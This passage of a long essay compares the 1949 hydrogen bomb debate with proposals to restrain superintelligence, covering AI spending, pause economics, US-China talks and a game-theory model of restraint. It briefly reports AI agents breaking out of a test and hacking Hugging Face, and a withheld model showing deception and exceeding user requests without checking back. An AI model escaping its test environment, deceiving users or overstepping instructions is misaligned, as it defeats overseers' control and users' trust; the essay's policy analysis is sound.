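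The General Advisory Committee's report listed the possible uses of the neutrons from the new reactors and said which ones its members wanted, without quantifying the trade-offs between them. Besides tritium for boosters, they wanted uranium-233, a fissionable material with civilian as well as military uses. They thought that converting uranium-235 to plutonium could hardly justify the reactors by itself, and they all hoped that nobody would need tritium for Supers. They were also unsure whether the Super would cost more or less than fission bombs per unit of area destroyed, and saw no chance that a smaller Super would be economical.

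The competition for neutrons gave the advisers a purely military argument against the Super, since each one built would mean fewer of the bombs that the country already knew how to make. But this was only a supporting argument, because the majority annex rests on dangers to mankind that "wholly outweigh any military advantage", and those dangers would be just as great if making tritium used no neutrons.

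The trade-off also mattered much less than it had seemed to. Bombs with lithium deuteride make most of their tritium as they explode, and the United States tested Mike before it could make much tritium at all. War on the Rocks dates the start of serious American production to late 1953, when the first of five reactors started up at Savannah River in South Carolina. Truman had ordered that plant in 1950 as part of a wider expansion, and it made plutonium too. Opponents who had relied on the argument that hydrogen bombs would mean fewer fission bombs would have lost it within a few years.

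### How much money is in AI

At the end of October 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up what five companies expected to spend that year on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment:

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
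| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including the AI company xAI | Up to $88 billion |
| Total | Up to $828 billion |

For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. In the third quarter, every company in the table except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than its operations brought in.

The companies have promised far more for later years. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have agreed to pay $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

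The $3 trillion combines orders due soon with leases that run for up to 30 years. The companies don't all count their commitments the same way, and some of the money is for things other than data centres. Adding the $3 trillion to the $828 billion would count some money twice, because some of what the companies have promised will appear as capital spending when they pay it.

### Why delay is expensive

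A sensible manager ignores sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered, when deciding what to do next. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have sunk $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Even managers who ignore that spending may have good reason to go ahead.

Suppose a company owes $10 billion a year for a data centre whether or not it uses it. Training a new model would cost another $1 billion and bring in $6 billion. The company would lose $5 billion if it trained the model and $10 billion if it left the building idle, so it goes ahead with a project it should never have started. But if it could earn $4 billion by running its existing models on the same chips instead, it would lose $6 billion, only $1 billion more than if it trained the new one.

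Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026) reports the research firm Bernstein's view that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them, and exceeds supply. Using chips for one purpose therefore means giving up another, as with neutrons in 1949. A company that stopped training could sell more computing to its customers, so a halt would cost it much less than its total investment suggests.

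Debt makes waiting harder because interest falls due on fixed dates. A company that has borrowed $100 billion at 6 per cent owes $500 million a month in interest whether or not it has a new product. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven of the companies have about $3 trillion in commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, on top of $770 billion in debt and leases that do.

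The companies also depend on one another. According to *Ookla*, a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the large cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders. If a pause kept those two from raising money, their suppliers would have data centres without tenants.

Competition is a further reason not to stop alone. The analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026) that the large companies were "in a game of leapfrog". In an invented example, two rivals each earn $10 billion a year. If one delays its next model alone, it loses customers and earns $4 billion while the other earns $14 billion. If both delay, each earns $9 billion. A company that would lose $6 billion by delaying alone, but only $1 billion if both delayed, could sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it before the others do.

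In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models' abilities. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported the call, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, so a slowdown could reduce its sales even if none of them lost ground to the others. This doesn't establish anyone's motives, but it means the industry has no single commercial interest in going ahead.

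### The benefits a country would give up

A country that gave up the Super would have lost a weapon, but one that gave up superintelligence would also lose any medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper goods that the technology might have provided. Those losses would hurt sick people as well as shareholders, and they are a better reason than lost profit for thinking that restraint would be a greater sacrifice in AI.

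A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that superintelligence would bring benefits worth B a year, and that a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing N years of those benefits. A delay of d years costs d × B. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp, it prevents an expected loss of Δp × N × B. The delay is worthwhile if

Δp > d/N.

If N is 100, a one-year delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and a ten-year delay by more than ten. The size of B doesn't affect this result because the catastrophe is measured in the same units. Nobody knows N, and someone who counts future generations will choose a much larger number than someone who counts only people alive today. For the Super, the civilian part of B was zero, so the advisers only had to weigh the bomb's danger against its military value.

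The calculation also depends on whether restraint ends. A short pause can be worthwhile even if it makes development only slightly safer, but a ban without an end date has to prevent a great deal of harm to be worthwhile. The ban proposed in the 2025 Superintelligence Statement would last until developers could satisfy scientists and the public.

Supporters of restraint can fairly reply that B should include only the benefits that require superintelligence. OpenAI was already advertising its 2026 Astra model for software engineering, professional work and science, and a ban on superintelligence would not have to take such models away. But nobody can say in advance which discoveries such models could not make. The advisers could approve using reactors to make uranium-233 for civilian power and refuse to make tritium for Supers. Separating uses would be harder with superintelligence, because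 the same system might design both medicines and weapons.

### Whether a pause would end the investment

Opponents can argue that even a short pause would do lasting damage. Progress depends on ever larger data centres, which companies have to fund years before earning anything from them. Investors supply the money because they expect better models. If a government stopped companies from training those models, share prices would fall, lenders would withdraw, and nobody would build the next round of data centres. A pause meant to last six months might therefore hold back progress for years.

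The market's reaction to September's call for a slowdown offers a little evidence of who profits from going ahead. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 1 per cent the following Monday. iFeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) relays CNBC's report that shares in the Japanese firm SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent and those in the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix more than 6 per cent. Shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet slipped only slightly in early trading.

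Six weeks later the spending plans were still enormous. The Nasdaq had a worse day on 30 October, when it fell 2.9 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to alarm at how much the companies were spending, along with a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Investors can evidently be alarmed by too much investment as well as too little. But in September they were reacting to a proposal to go more slowly, which Bernstein distinguished from a pause. An enforced halt, which nobody has tried, could have a much larger effect.

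Even if investment fell severely, companies could keep earning money from the existing data centres. Private investors might be slow to return, but the government could also provide funding, as it did for the Super. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed for decades might welcome a collapse in investment, since a lack of money would help enforce the delay.

Supporters of regulation can argue that the dependence on capital helps their case, because a few companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars are easier to regulate than thousands that need very little. These companies publish accounts and need loans, electricity and building permits, all of which a government can regulate. Journalists can add up the companies' planned spending to the nearest billion dollars, which they could not have done for a secret weapons programme.

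This is a good reply about enforcement, but a weaker one about whether a government would want to enforce anything. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia." A few technology stocks make up an outsized share of the American market, so restraining the companies would put many voters' savings at risk. Truman would have risked political damage by refusing the Super, but not a fall in share prices. The advantage of dealing with a few companies will also shrink if cheaper training lets smaller ones catch up, and it does not extend to companies in China.

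### What OpenAI held back

Companies can resist commercial pressure, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. The reporter Seetharaman wrote on 1 September that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

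Companies do not always ship whatever they can. The clearest case is OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. On 28 September, in the middle of a race with its competitors, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

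OpenAI's decision not to release one model does not show that a company would give up superintelligence. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and releasing it could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits, so safety and profit may have favored the same decision. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It did not renounce the abilities that the withheld model was meant to have. In the 1949 debate, the closer parallel would be rejecting a faulty bomb design, rather than deciding that nobody should build the bomb.

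GPT-6 Astra is the better test of whether a company will hold back something that works, because the worry was that the model was too capable. OpenAI delayed the model and restricted its use, but went on to sell it. The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers and planned to offer the model to paying customers within days.

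Anyone making an argument about profit should therefore specify who would lose money under the proposed restraint and whether they could earn it back by selling something else. Much of the $3 trillion in computing could serve customers of existing models, so it is a mistake to count the whole sum as the price of not building superintelligence. It is also a mistake to conclude that companies will restrain themselves if the only evidence is a product that they withdrew and soon replaced.

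## Whether a rival would hold back too

A company that would slow down only if its competitors did needs a government to impose a rule on all of them, but no government can impose that rule on a foreign power. A country that wants a rival to hold back must offer it an agreement or threaten it. If neither works, the country must decide whether to hold back alone. In October 1949, Fermi and Rabi proposed offering an agreement. The six advisers who signed the majority annex thought the United States should give up the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union built one.

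### The pledge and the stockpile

Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a "solemn pledge not to proceed in the development or construction" of hydrogen bombs. Bundy quotes their proposal in The New York Review of Books. The pledge would have covered only hydrogen bombs, so the United States and the Soviet Union could have gone on making fission bombs, and neither would have had to admit inspectors. Fermi and Rabi wrote that if another country produced or used a hydrogen bomb, the American stock of fission bombs was enough for "military" retaliation.

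The majority relied on the same stockpile for a reprisal but drew a stronger conclusion from it. They answered the objection that the Soviets might succeed by arguing that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviets from building it. A Soviet refusal to hold back, though bad news, would therefore give the United States no reason to reverse a decision against developing the weapon.

The size of the US stockpile gives a rough test of this argument. According to figures the government later declassified, the country had about 170 fission bombs at the end of 1949 and about 1,170 nuclear weapons at the end of 1953, before it had many hydrogen bombs. McMahon thought one Super would equal 143 fission bombs, which makes the stockpile equivalent to about one Super in 1949 and eight in 1953. DuBridge put the number at thirty, which makes it equivalent to nearly six Supers in 1949 and 39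 in 1953. The argument was weak when the advisers made it, at least by McMahon's figure, but it became much stronger within the time anyone expected the Soviets to need. The arithmetic leaves out whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack, which was McMahon's real worry.

The majority hoped that the Soviets would follow an American example, but their recommendation did not depend on this separate, weaker claim. The claim did not persuade Acheson, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for it. Anyone who cites the majority annex today to show that a rival will follow a good example is relying on the claim its signatories did least to support.

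### What Stalin would have made of it

Soviet physicists were working on the weapon well before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who became its best-known designer and later a dissident, recalled in his *Memoirs* (1990) that in 1948 he joined a group studying it. Bundy saw no sign that the Soviet leaders hesitated. They knew from their own scientists, from Fuchs and from occasional public remarks by Americans that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

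German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who wrote about the programme's history in the 1990s, dated the government's formal decision to build a thermonuclear weapon to 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. That doesn't prove Truman caused it, because Soviet research was already well under way. But research in 1948 doesn't show that the Soviet government had decided to build the weapon whatever Washington did, and people who say that the rival "was building it anyway" usually have evidence only of the research.

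Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief Beria from going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen an American decision to abandon or suspend the work as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and pressed on either way. This is the best testimony on the point, and Sakharov had no obvious motive to flatter either government. But he was 28 in 1949, had no part in Stalin's deliberations, and was writing decades later about a hypothetical.

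York's timelines are compatible with Sakharov's recollection, though the two are often set against each other. Sakharov was judging whether the Soviets would have gone ahead, while York was judging how much that would have harmed the United States. York thought that a late American start would have been soon enough, but Strauss denied that the country would have had the time. Someone who believes both Sakharov and York will hold roughly the position of the majority annex, that restraint would have failed to stop the Soviet bomb but would have done the United States little harm.

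### The offer nobody made

Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, but not whether they would still build it if the United States proposed a bargain. Bundy thought this was the real failure of 1950. He imagined a ban on thermonuclear tests, under which neither government would have set off a fusion explosion large enough to send debris into the world's atmosphere. Since nobody could be sure of a design without testing it, the ban would have blocked the weapon while leaving theorists free to work. It would have required no inspectors on Soviet territory, and inspection was the part of the 1946 American plan that Moscow had rejected most sharply.

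Fermi and Rabi's annex already contained most of this, and Bundy thought one more discussion might have turned it into a workable proposal. As far as he could discover, nobody asked them to elaborate. The advisers kept their promise of secrecy while the Super's supporters lobbied, which Rabi later regretted. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the 1946 plan, and the Soviet rejection of it had made them wary of anything that seemed lenient about inspection. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that a plan less binding than the existing one would provoke too much dissent within the government to be approved before Truman decided.

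Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, tried again in early 1952, telling Acheson that the first true thermonuclear test would end the last chance of preventing these weapons. By then Acheson would not try to stop a programme that was succeeding. Bundy claimed only that nobody tried to find out whether Stalin would have accepted a test ban.

There is reason to doubt that Stalin would have held back. The Soviet Union was far behind in fission bombs, and a ban would have denied it a weapon that might help it catch up. Lawrence and Alvarez reasoned similarly when they guessed that it was pursuing fusion. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that China will not talk seriously about control until its AI is as capable as America's. Bundy concluded that a ban works only before anyone has the weapon. If both are right, there is only a short time for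 an agreement on superintelligence, after China has nearly caught up and before anyone has built it.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

In 1949 the Americans guessed that their rival was working on the weapon, and guessed correctly. They were less lucky on other occasions. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, collected cases in which a government raced against an opponent who was not racing:

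| Supposed gap | What the government feared | What was true | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany would get a fission bomb first | Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942 | The United States built the bomb, at a peak cost of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year |
| Bombers, 1954–57 | The Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers | They had 30 of the M-4 type in 1956 and only ever built 93 | The United States built up a fleet of over 2,500 |
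| Missiles, 1957–61 | The Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 | American analysts found four | The United States rushed to build its own |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty | President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969 and closed the programme | The Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history |

In the missile case, the United States turned out to have about forty missiles to the Soviets' four. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the research organisation RAND, concluded that the Soviet leaders had chosen not to make a crash effort during the only period when one might have let them disarm the United States. Belfield estimates that the rush brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years, and that the wartime project may have brought the fission bomb forward by a decade.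 Both figures are speculative. He fears that people who worry about AI risk will make the same mistake by joining an all-out national effort to reach AGI because they think China has one.

Belfield also mentions counterexamples, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build a fission bomb. The hydrogen bomb is another. His cases don't show how often a feared race is real, because he was looking for mistakes. They do show that well-informed people with access to secret intelligence have been wrong by a factor of about a hundred, in the direction that favoured building.

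The biological weapons case is more awkward for supporters of restraint than the other three, because it comes closest to testing what the majority annex proposed. Under Nixon, the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which did not believe it had done so and went ahead with its own, much as Sakharov said Stalin would have done with the hydrogen bomb. But the United States could tolerate this because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and no such attack came.

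Belfield's benchmark for an all-out AI effort was the Manhattan Project's spending of 0.4 per cent of GDP, the equivalent of about $84 billion a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez added up the plans of five companies that expect to spend nearly ten times as much in 2026, though not all of it in the United States or on AI. If spending is the test, the American side is already making an all-out effort, and the open question is whether China is too.

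### Whether a lost lead can be regained

Opponents of restraint argue that a country that falls behind in AI won't get a second chance. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* says that "Falling behind may mean never catching up." In this account, each stage of AI development is faster than the last, so every American delay puts China further ahead, and Chinese dominance would outlast everyone now living. If that is true, York's reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because it relies on the United States being able to start late and recover.

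Suppose two countries improve their AI in the same way and one is three months behind. The follower reaches each level three months after the leader however fast both are going, but that lag matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead puts it ahead by a factor of 2^3 = 8.

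Acceleration can turn a small lead into a large advantage, as the Examiner fears. But the follower still reaches the same point three months later, so "never" is true only if the leader uses those months to stop it, such as by crippling its data centres or cutting off its chips. The United States was the only country with a fission bomb for four years and took no such action to stop the Soviet Union from building one. An AI leader might be more ruthless, or its systems might make the job easier, but it is harder to argue for what a country would do with a lead than for how fast the lead would grow.

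The United States has not always treated its AI lead as irreplaceable either. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, and critics accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong (2026) recount the announcement in a Fortune article and call the "AI race" a misnomer.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

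The usual reply to the race argument is that nobody wins a race to a system that nobody can control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks finishing first is safe, but by itself it does not show that a country should hold back alone, since the rival may still build the same uncontrollable system. It does give each government a reason to want the other to stop, which makes an agreement more attractive, but each still needs some assurance that the other will do so.

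### How China is behaving

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection to a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that he based it on China's unwillingness to cooperate internationally, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called the idea that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS" in an interview for CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

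Neither man can observe what China would do, but there is evidence of what it is doing now. In a comparison of the two countries' strategies, Brookings reports that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. They want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and the military and security agencies want it too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that Chinese developers are competing differently from American ones, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry.

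A country that stays out of a race because it lacks the chips is not showing restraint, and may join once it has them. Anthropic wants tight export controls to preserve the American lead. It thinks Chinese laboratories have come close only through their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

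Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Brookings puts the lag at several months or more. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The gap would be wider if the comparison included models that American companies have not released.

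If China kept up its pace, the United States would lose its lead by pausing for more than about three months. But Chinese laboratories would also slow down, to the extent that they learn from American models, once they had nothing newer to copy. Open weights have the opposite effect, because people in any country who already have the model can keep using and modifying it during a pause. Nobody has measured the net effect.

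President Xi Jinping has at least talked about the danger, saying at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks he may mean it out of self-interest, because an AI that spread chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American company that is rushing. This is an inference about the party's thinking, but if it is right, Xi has a motive for restraint that Stalin lacked, since Stalin had no reason to fear that his own hydrogen bomb would turn on him.

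Beijing also seems to have conditions. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers read as setting them out. It called for separating "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and for proof from the United States that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second demand mostly met already, since Washington has restricted some American releases while exempting Chinese open-weight models from the same framework. For example, the US government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. The United States has therefore held its own companies back without asking China for anything in return, though it delayed only their products, not their research.

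### What governments have agreed to

Unlike Washington and Moscow in 1949, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for AI, have begun to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

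The American name for the dialogue is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. A reader who takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense would think the two countries had begun negotiating over systems far beyond human ability, when they had agreed to exchange views about AI in general.

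In November Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but would share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on the 19th. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

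None of these measures restricts what anyone can build. The incident channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than Fermi and Rabi's pledge. The Center for American Progress had recommended such a channel before the September talks, and also wanted the two sides to define the kind of threat that would justify slowing down. The channel was easy to agree on, since it slows neither country's progress. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States is considering a pause, it has to get serious about securing reciprocal Chinese restraint, and the agreements so far do not provide it.

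The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is open to more countries but commits them to even less. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that month that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Fermi and Rabi also wanted to invite every nation, but to join a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb, and their proposal would have been worthless without the Soviet Union. The Paris Call contains no such promise, and it lacks the United States and China, the two countries whose promise would matter most.

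Some proposals fall between an exchange of views and a ban. *Before parity*, from China Books Review, suggests that when a new model clearly surpasses everything before it, its makers should give others time to repair their defences. The United States would do this now, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. China would benefit immediately, which gives it a reason to sign, but nobody would learn whether it keeps its promise until it is ahead. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer.

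### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that can't persuade a rival to hold back might threaten it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe a system of such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The three think the situation already looks roughly like this, and want governments to make it stable by stating in advance how they would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities.

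The majority in 1949 meant to deter the Soviets from using a Super. Sabotage is supposed to deter a rival from finishing a superintelligence, which is closer to Fermi and Rabi's phrase about retaliation for "production or use". This is harder, because an attack is obvious once it happens, whereas a saboteur has to find the project, recognise that it is close to superintelligence and stop it in time, without starting a war. Sabotage might also have no physical target if the decisive step turned out to be a better algorithm running on ordinary chips.

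The threat also applies to both sides, since China could attack American data centres as readily as the United States could attack Chinese ones. A government that believes it could never regain a lost lead has the strongest reason to attack before it loses. That belief is usually given as a reason to race, but if both governments hold it, it is also a reason to expect the race to end in sabotage before either wins.

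### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows which beliefs lead to restraint. Suppose a country has to choose between building superintelligence and holding back, and if it builds, its rival races too. Let

- q be the chance that the rival builds even if the country holds back,
- C be the loss in a catastrophe, such as an AI system that nobody can control,
- L be the loss if only the rival has superintelligence and there is no catastrophe,
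- r1 be the chance of catastrophe if one country builds alone, and
- r2 be the chance of catastrophe if both race.

If the country holds back and the rival does too, it loses nothing. If the rival builds, the country expects to lose C with probability r1 and L otherwise. If both race, it expects to lose r2·C. It should therefore hold back if

q[r1·C + (1 − r1)·L] < r2·C.

The numbers that follow are invented. Let C = 100, r1 = 0.1 and r2 = 0.2, which assumes that racing doubles the danger because both sides cut corners. The right-hand side is then 20.

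| L | Expected loss if the rival builds alone | Hold back if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | Any value |
| 20 | 28 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 46 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.20 |

With L = 5, holding back is better even if the rival is certain to build. The same is true for any L below C(r2 − r1)/(1 − r1), which is about 11. Above that, whether holding back is better depends on q. With L = 40, the country should hold back only if the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

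The people in this debate seldom give numbers, but their arguments imply values:

| Who | Chance the rival builds anyway (q) | Loss if only the rival has it (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority annex, 1949 | Possibly high, but it doesn't matter | Small, because fission bombs suffice |
| Fermi and Rabi | A pledge might lower it | Small, for the same reason |
| Joint Chiefs and Truman | Close to 1 | Large ("intolerable") |
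| Washington Examiner | Close to 1 | Nearly as bad as a catastrophe |
| Graylin | Well below 1 | Not the point at issue |
| Belfield | Often lower than experts believe | Not the point at issue |

Other arguments fit into the table as ways to lower L or q. York's late start lowers L, since a country that can catch up loses less. Verification helps lower q, because a rival that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. A threat of sabotage is also meant to lower q, but it adds a risk of war that the model leaves out.

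The reply that nobody can win a race to an uncontrollable system is a claim about r1 and r2. Suppose catastrophe is 90 per cent likely whoever builds, so that both are 0.9, and keep L at 40. Holding back is then better if q is below 90/94, or about 0.96. If the rival is certain to build, holding back is worse than racing by 4 points out of 100. So people who think catastrophe is very likely whoever builds have good reason to hold back even if there is only a small chance that the rival will stop too, but they can't claim that restraint would save anyone if the rival builds anyway.

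The most serious omission is the gain from winning. With no gain, and L still at 40, the losses look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | 46 |
| Country builds | 10 | 20 |

The country does best to make the same choice as its rival, whether that is to build or to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt one another. Credible assurances are then enough for both to hold back. But if building alone without a catastrophe brings a gain G, the expected loss from building while the rival holds back becomes 10 − 0.9·G, which is below zero once G is more than about 11. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances no longer help, and each side needs some way to punish or prevent cheating.

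The size of G is probably the largest difference between the two cases. A country that alone had the Super in 1955 would have had a bigger bomb than it needed, so G was modest for anyone who shared the advisers' view of the weapon's military value. People who expect superintelligence to bring cures, wealth and military supremacy think G is enormous, so they will not trust a rival to keep a pledge it would gain so much by breaking. G is near zero for people who think the makers of superintelligence could not control it, and in their view an agreement needs mainly trust. People therefore disagree about whether China would hold back partly because they disagree about what either country would gain from superintelligence.

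Anyone who argues from a rival's behaviour should explain how likely the rival is to build the system if their own country holds back, and how much worse off their country would be if the rival did. The argument fails if the only evidence is that the rival is working on the system now. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but that doesn't show how it would have responded to an offer of mutual restraint, which it never received.

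## Whether the danger lies in using the thing or in making it

Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge between governments because governments would decide whether to use the hydrogen bomb. Many people who fear superintelligence expect a disaster that no government would choose. This difference affects how far the moral argument of 1949 applies to AI.

### What the annexes condemned

The moral argument started from the Super's lack of any natural limit. The General Advisory Committee expected the radioactivity to grow in proportion to the explosion, and Fermi and Rabi pointed out that only a very large Super had any advantage over fission bombs. The effects of a Super large enough to be worth building could not be confined to a military target.

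The majority concluded that using the Super would involve "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi thought nobody could justify its use on any ethical ground that gives a human being "a certain individuality and dignity", even a resident of an enemy country. They expected a war fought with it to leave hatreds lasting generations, and judged the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

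Nearly all of this is about what a government would do with the bomb, since someone has to decide to slaughter civilians. Fermi and Rabi also wrote that the weapon's "very existence and the knowledge of its construction" endangered humanity, but a stored bomb is dangerous mainly because somebody may use it. The main exception is the majority's fear that radioactivity from a few explosions might have global effects, reaching people nobody had aimed at, including Americans.

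On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi treated building the bomb and using it as separate questions. Galison and Bernstein quote Lilienthal's diary, which records Fermi's view that the country must explore and build the weapon, and that this "doesn't foreclose the question" of using it. Buckley saw no moral difference between killing some number of people and killing several times as many, and Conant replied that there were grades of morality. By Sunday, each of the three had signed one of the two annexes against building the bomb. Neither annex gives much explanation of why a government could not build the weapon without using it, which is roughly what happened.

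The Super's supporters used this gap in their arguments. McMahon suggested that a government could warn a city's inhabitants to leave before attacking it, and listed targets such as fleets, oil fields and submarine pens. In November 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. In January they added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake, that war itself was immoral, and that the blame fell on whoever started it. DuBridge had already given the best reply to this kind of argument, which was that he did not need to prove fission bombs moral and the Super immoral, because a country in a bad moral position could still avoid making it worse.

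Use was a real prospect. According to *Three Questions About John von Neumann* (Nathanson, 2023), von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design both atomic and hydrogen bombs, wanted a surprise attack on the Soviet Union before it could retaliate. McMahon favoured some form of ultimatum, under which the United States might attack if the Soviets tried to develop a hydrogen bomb.

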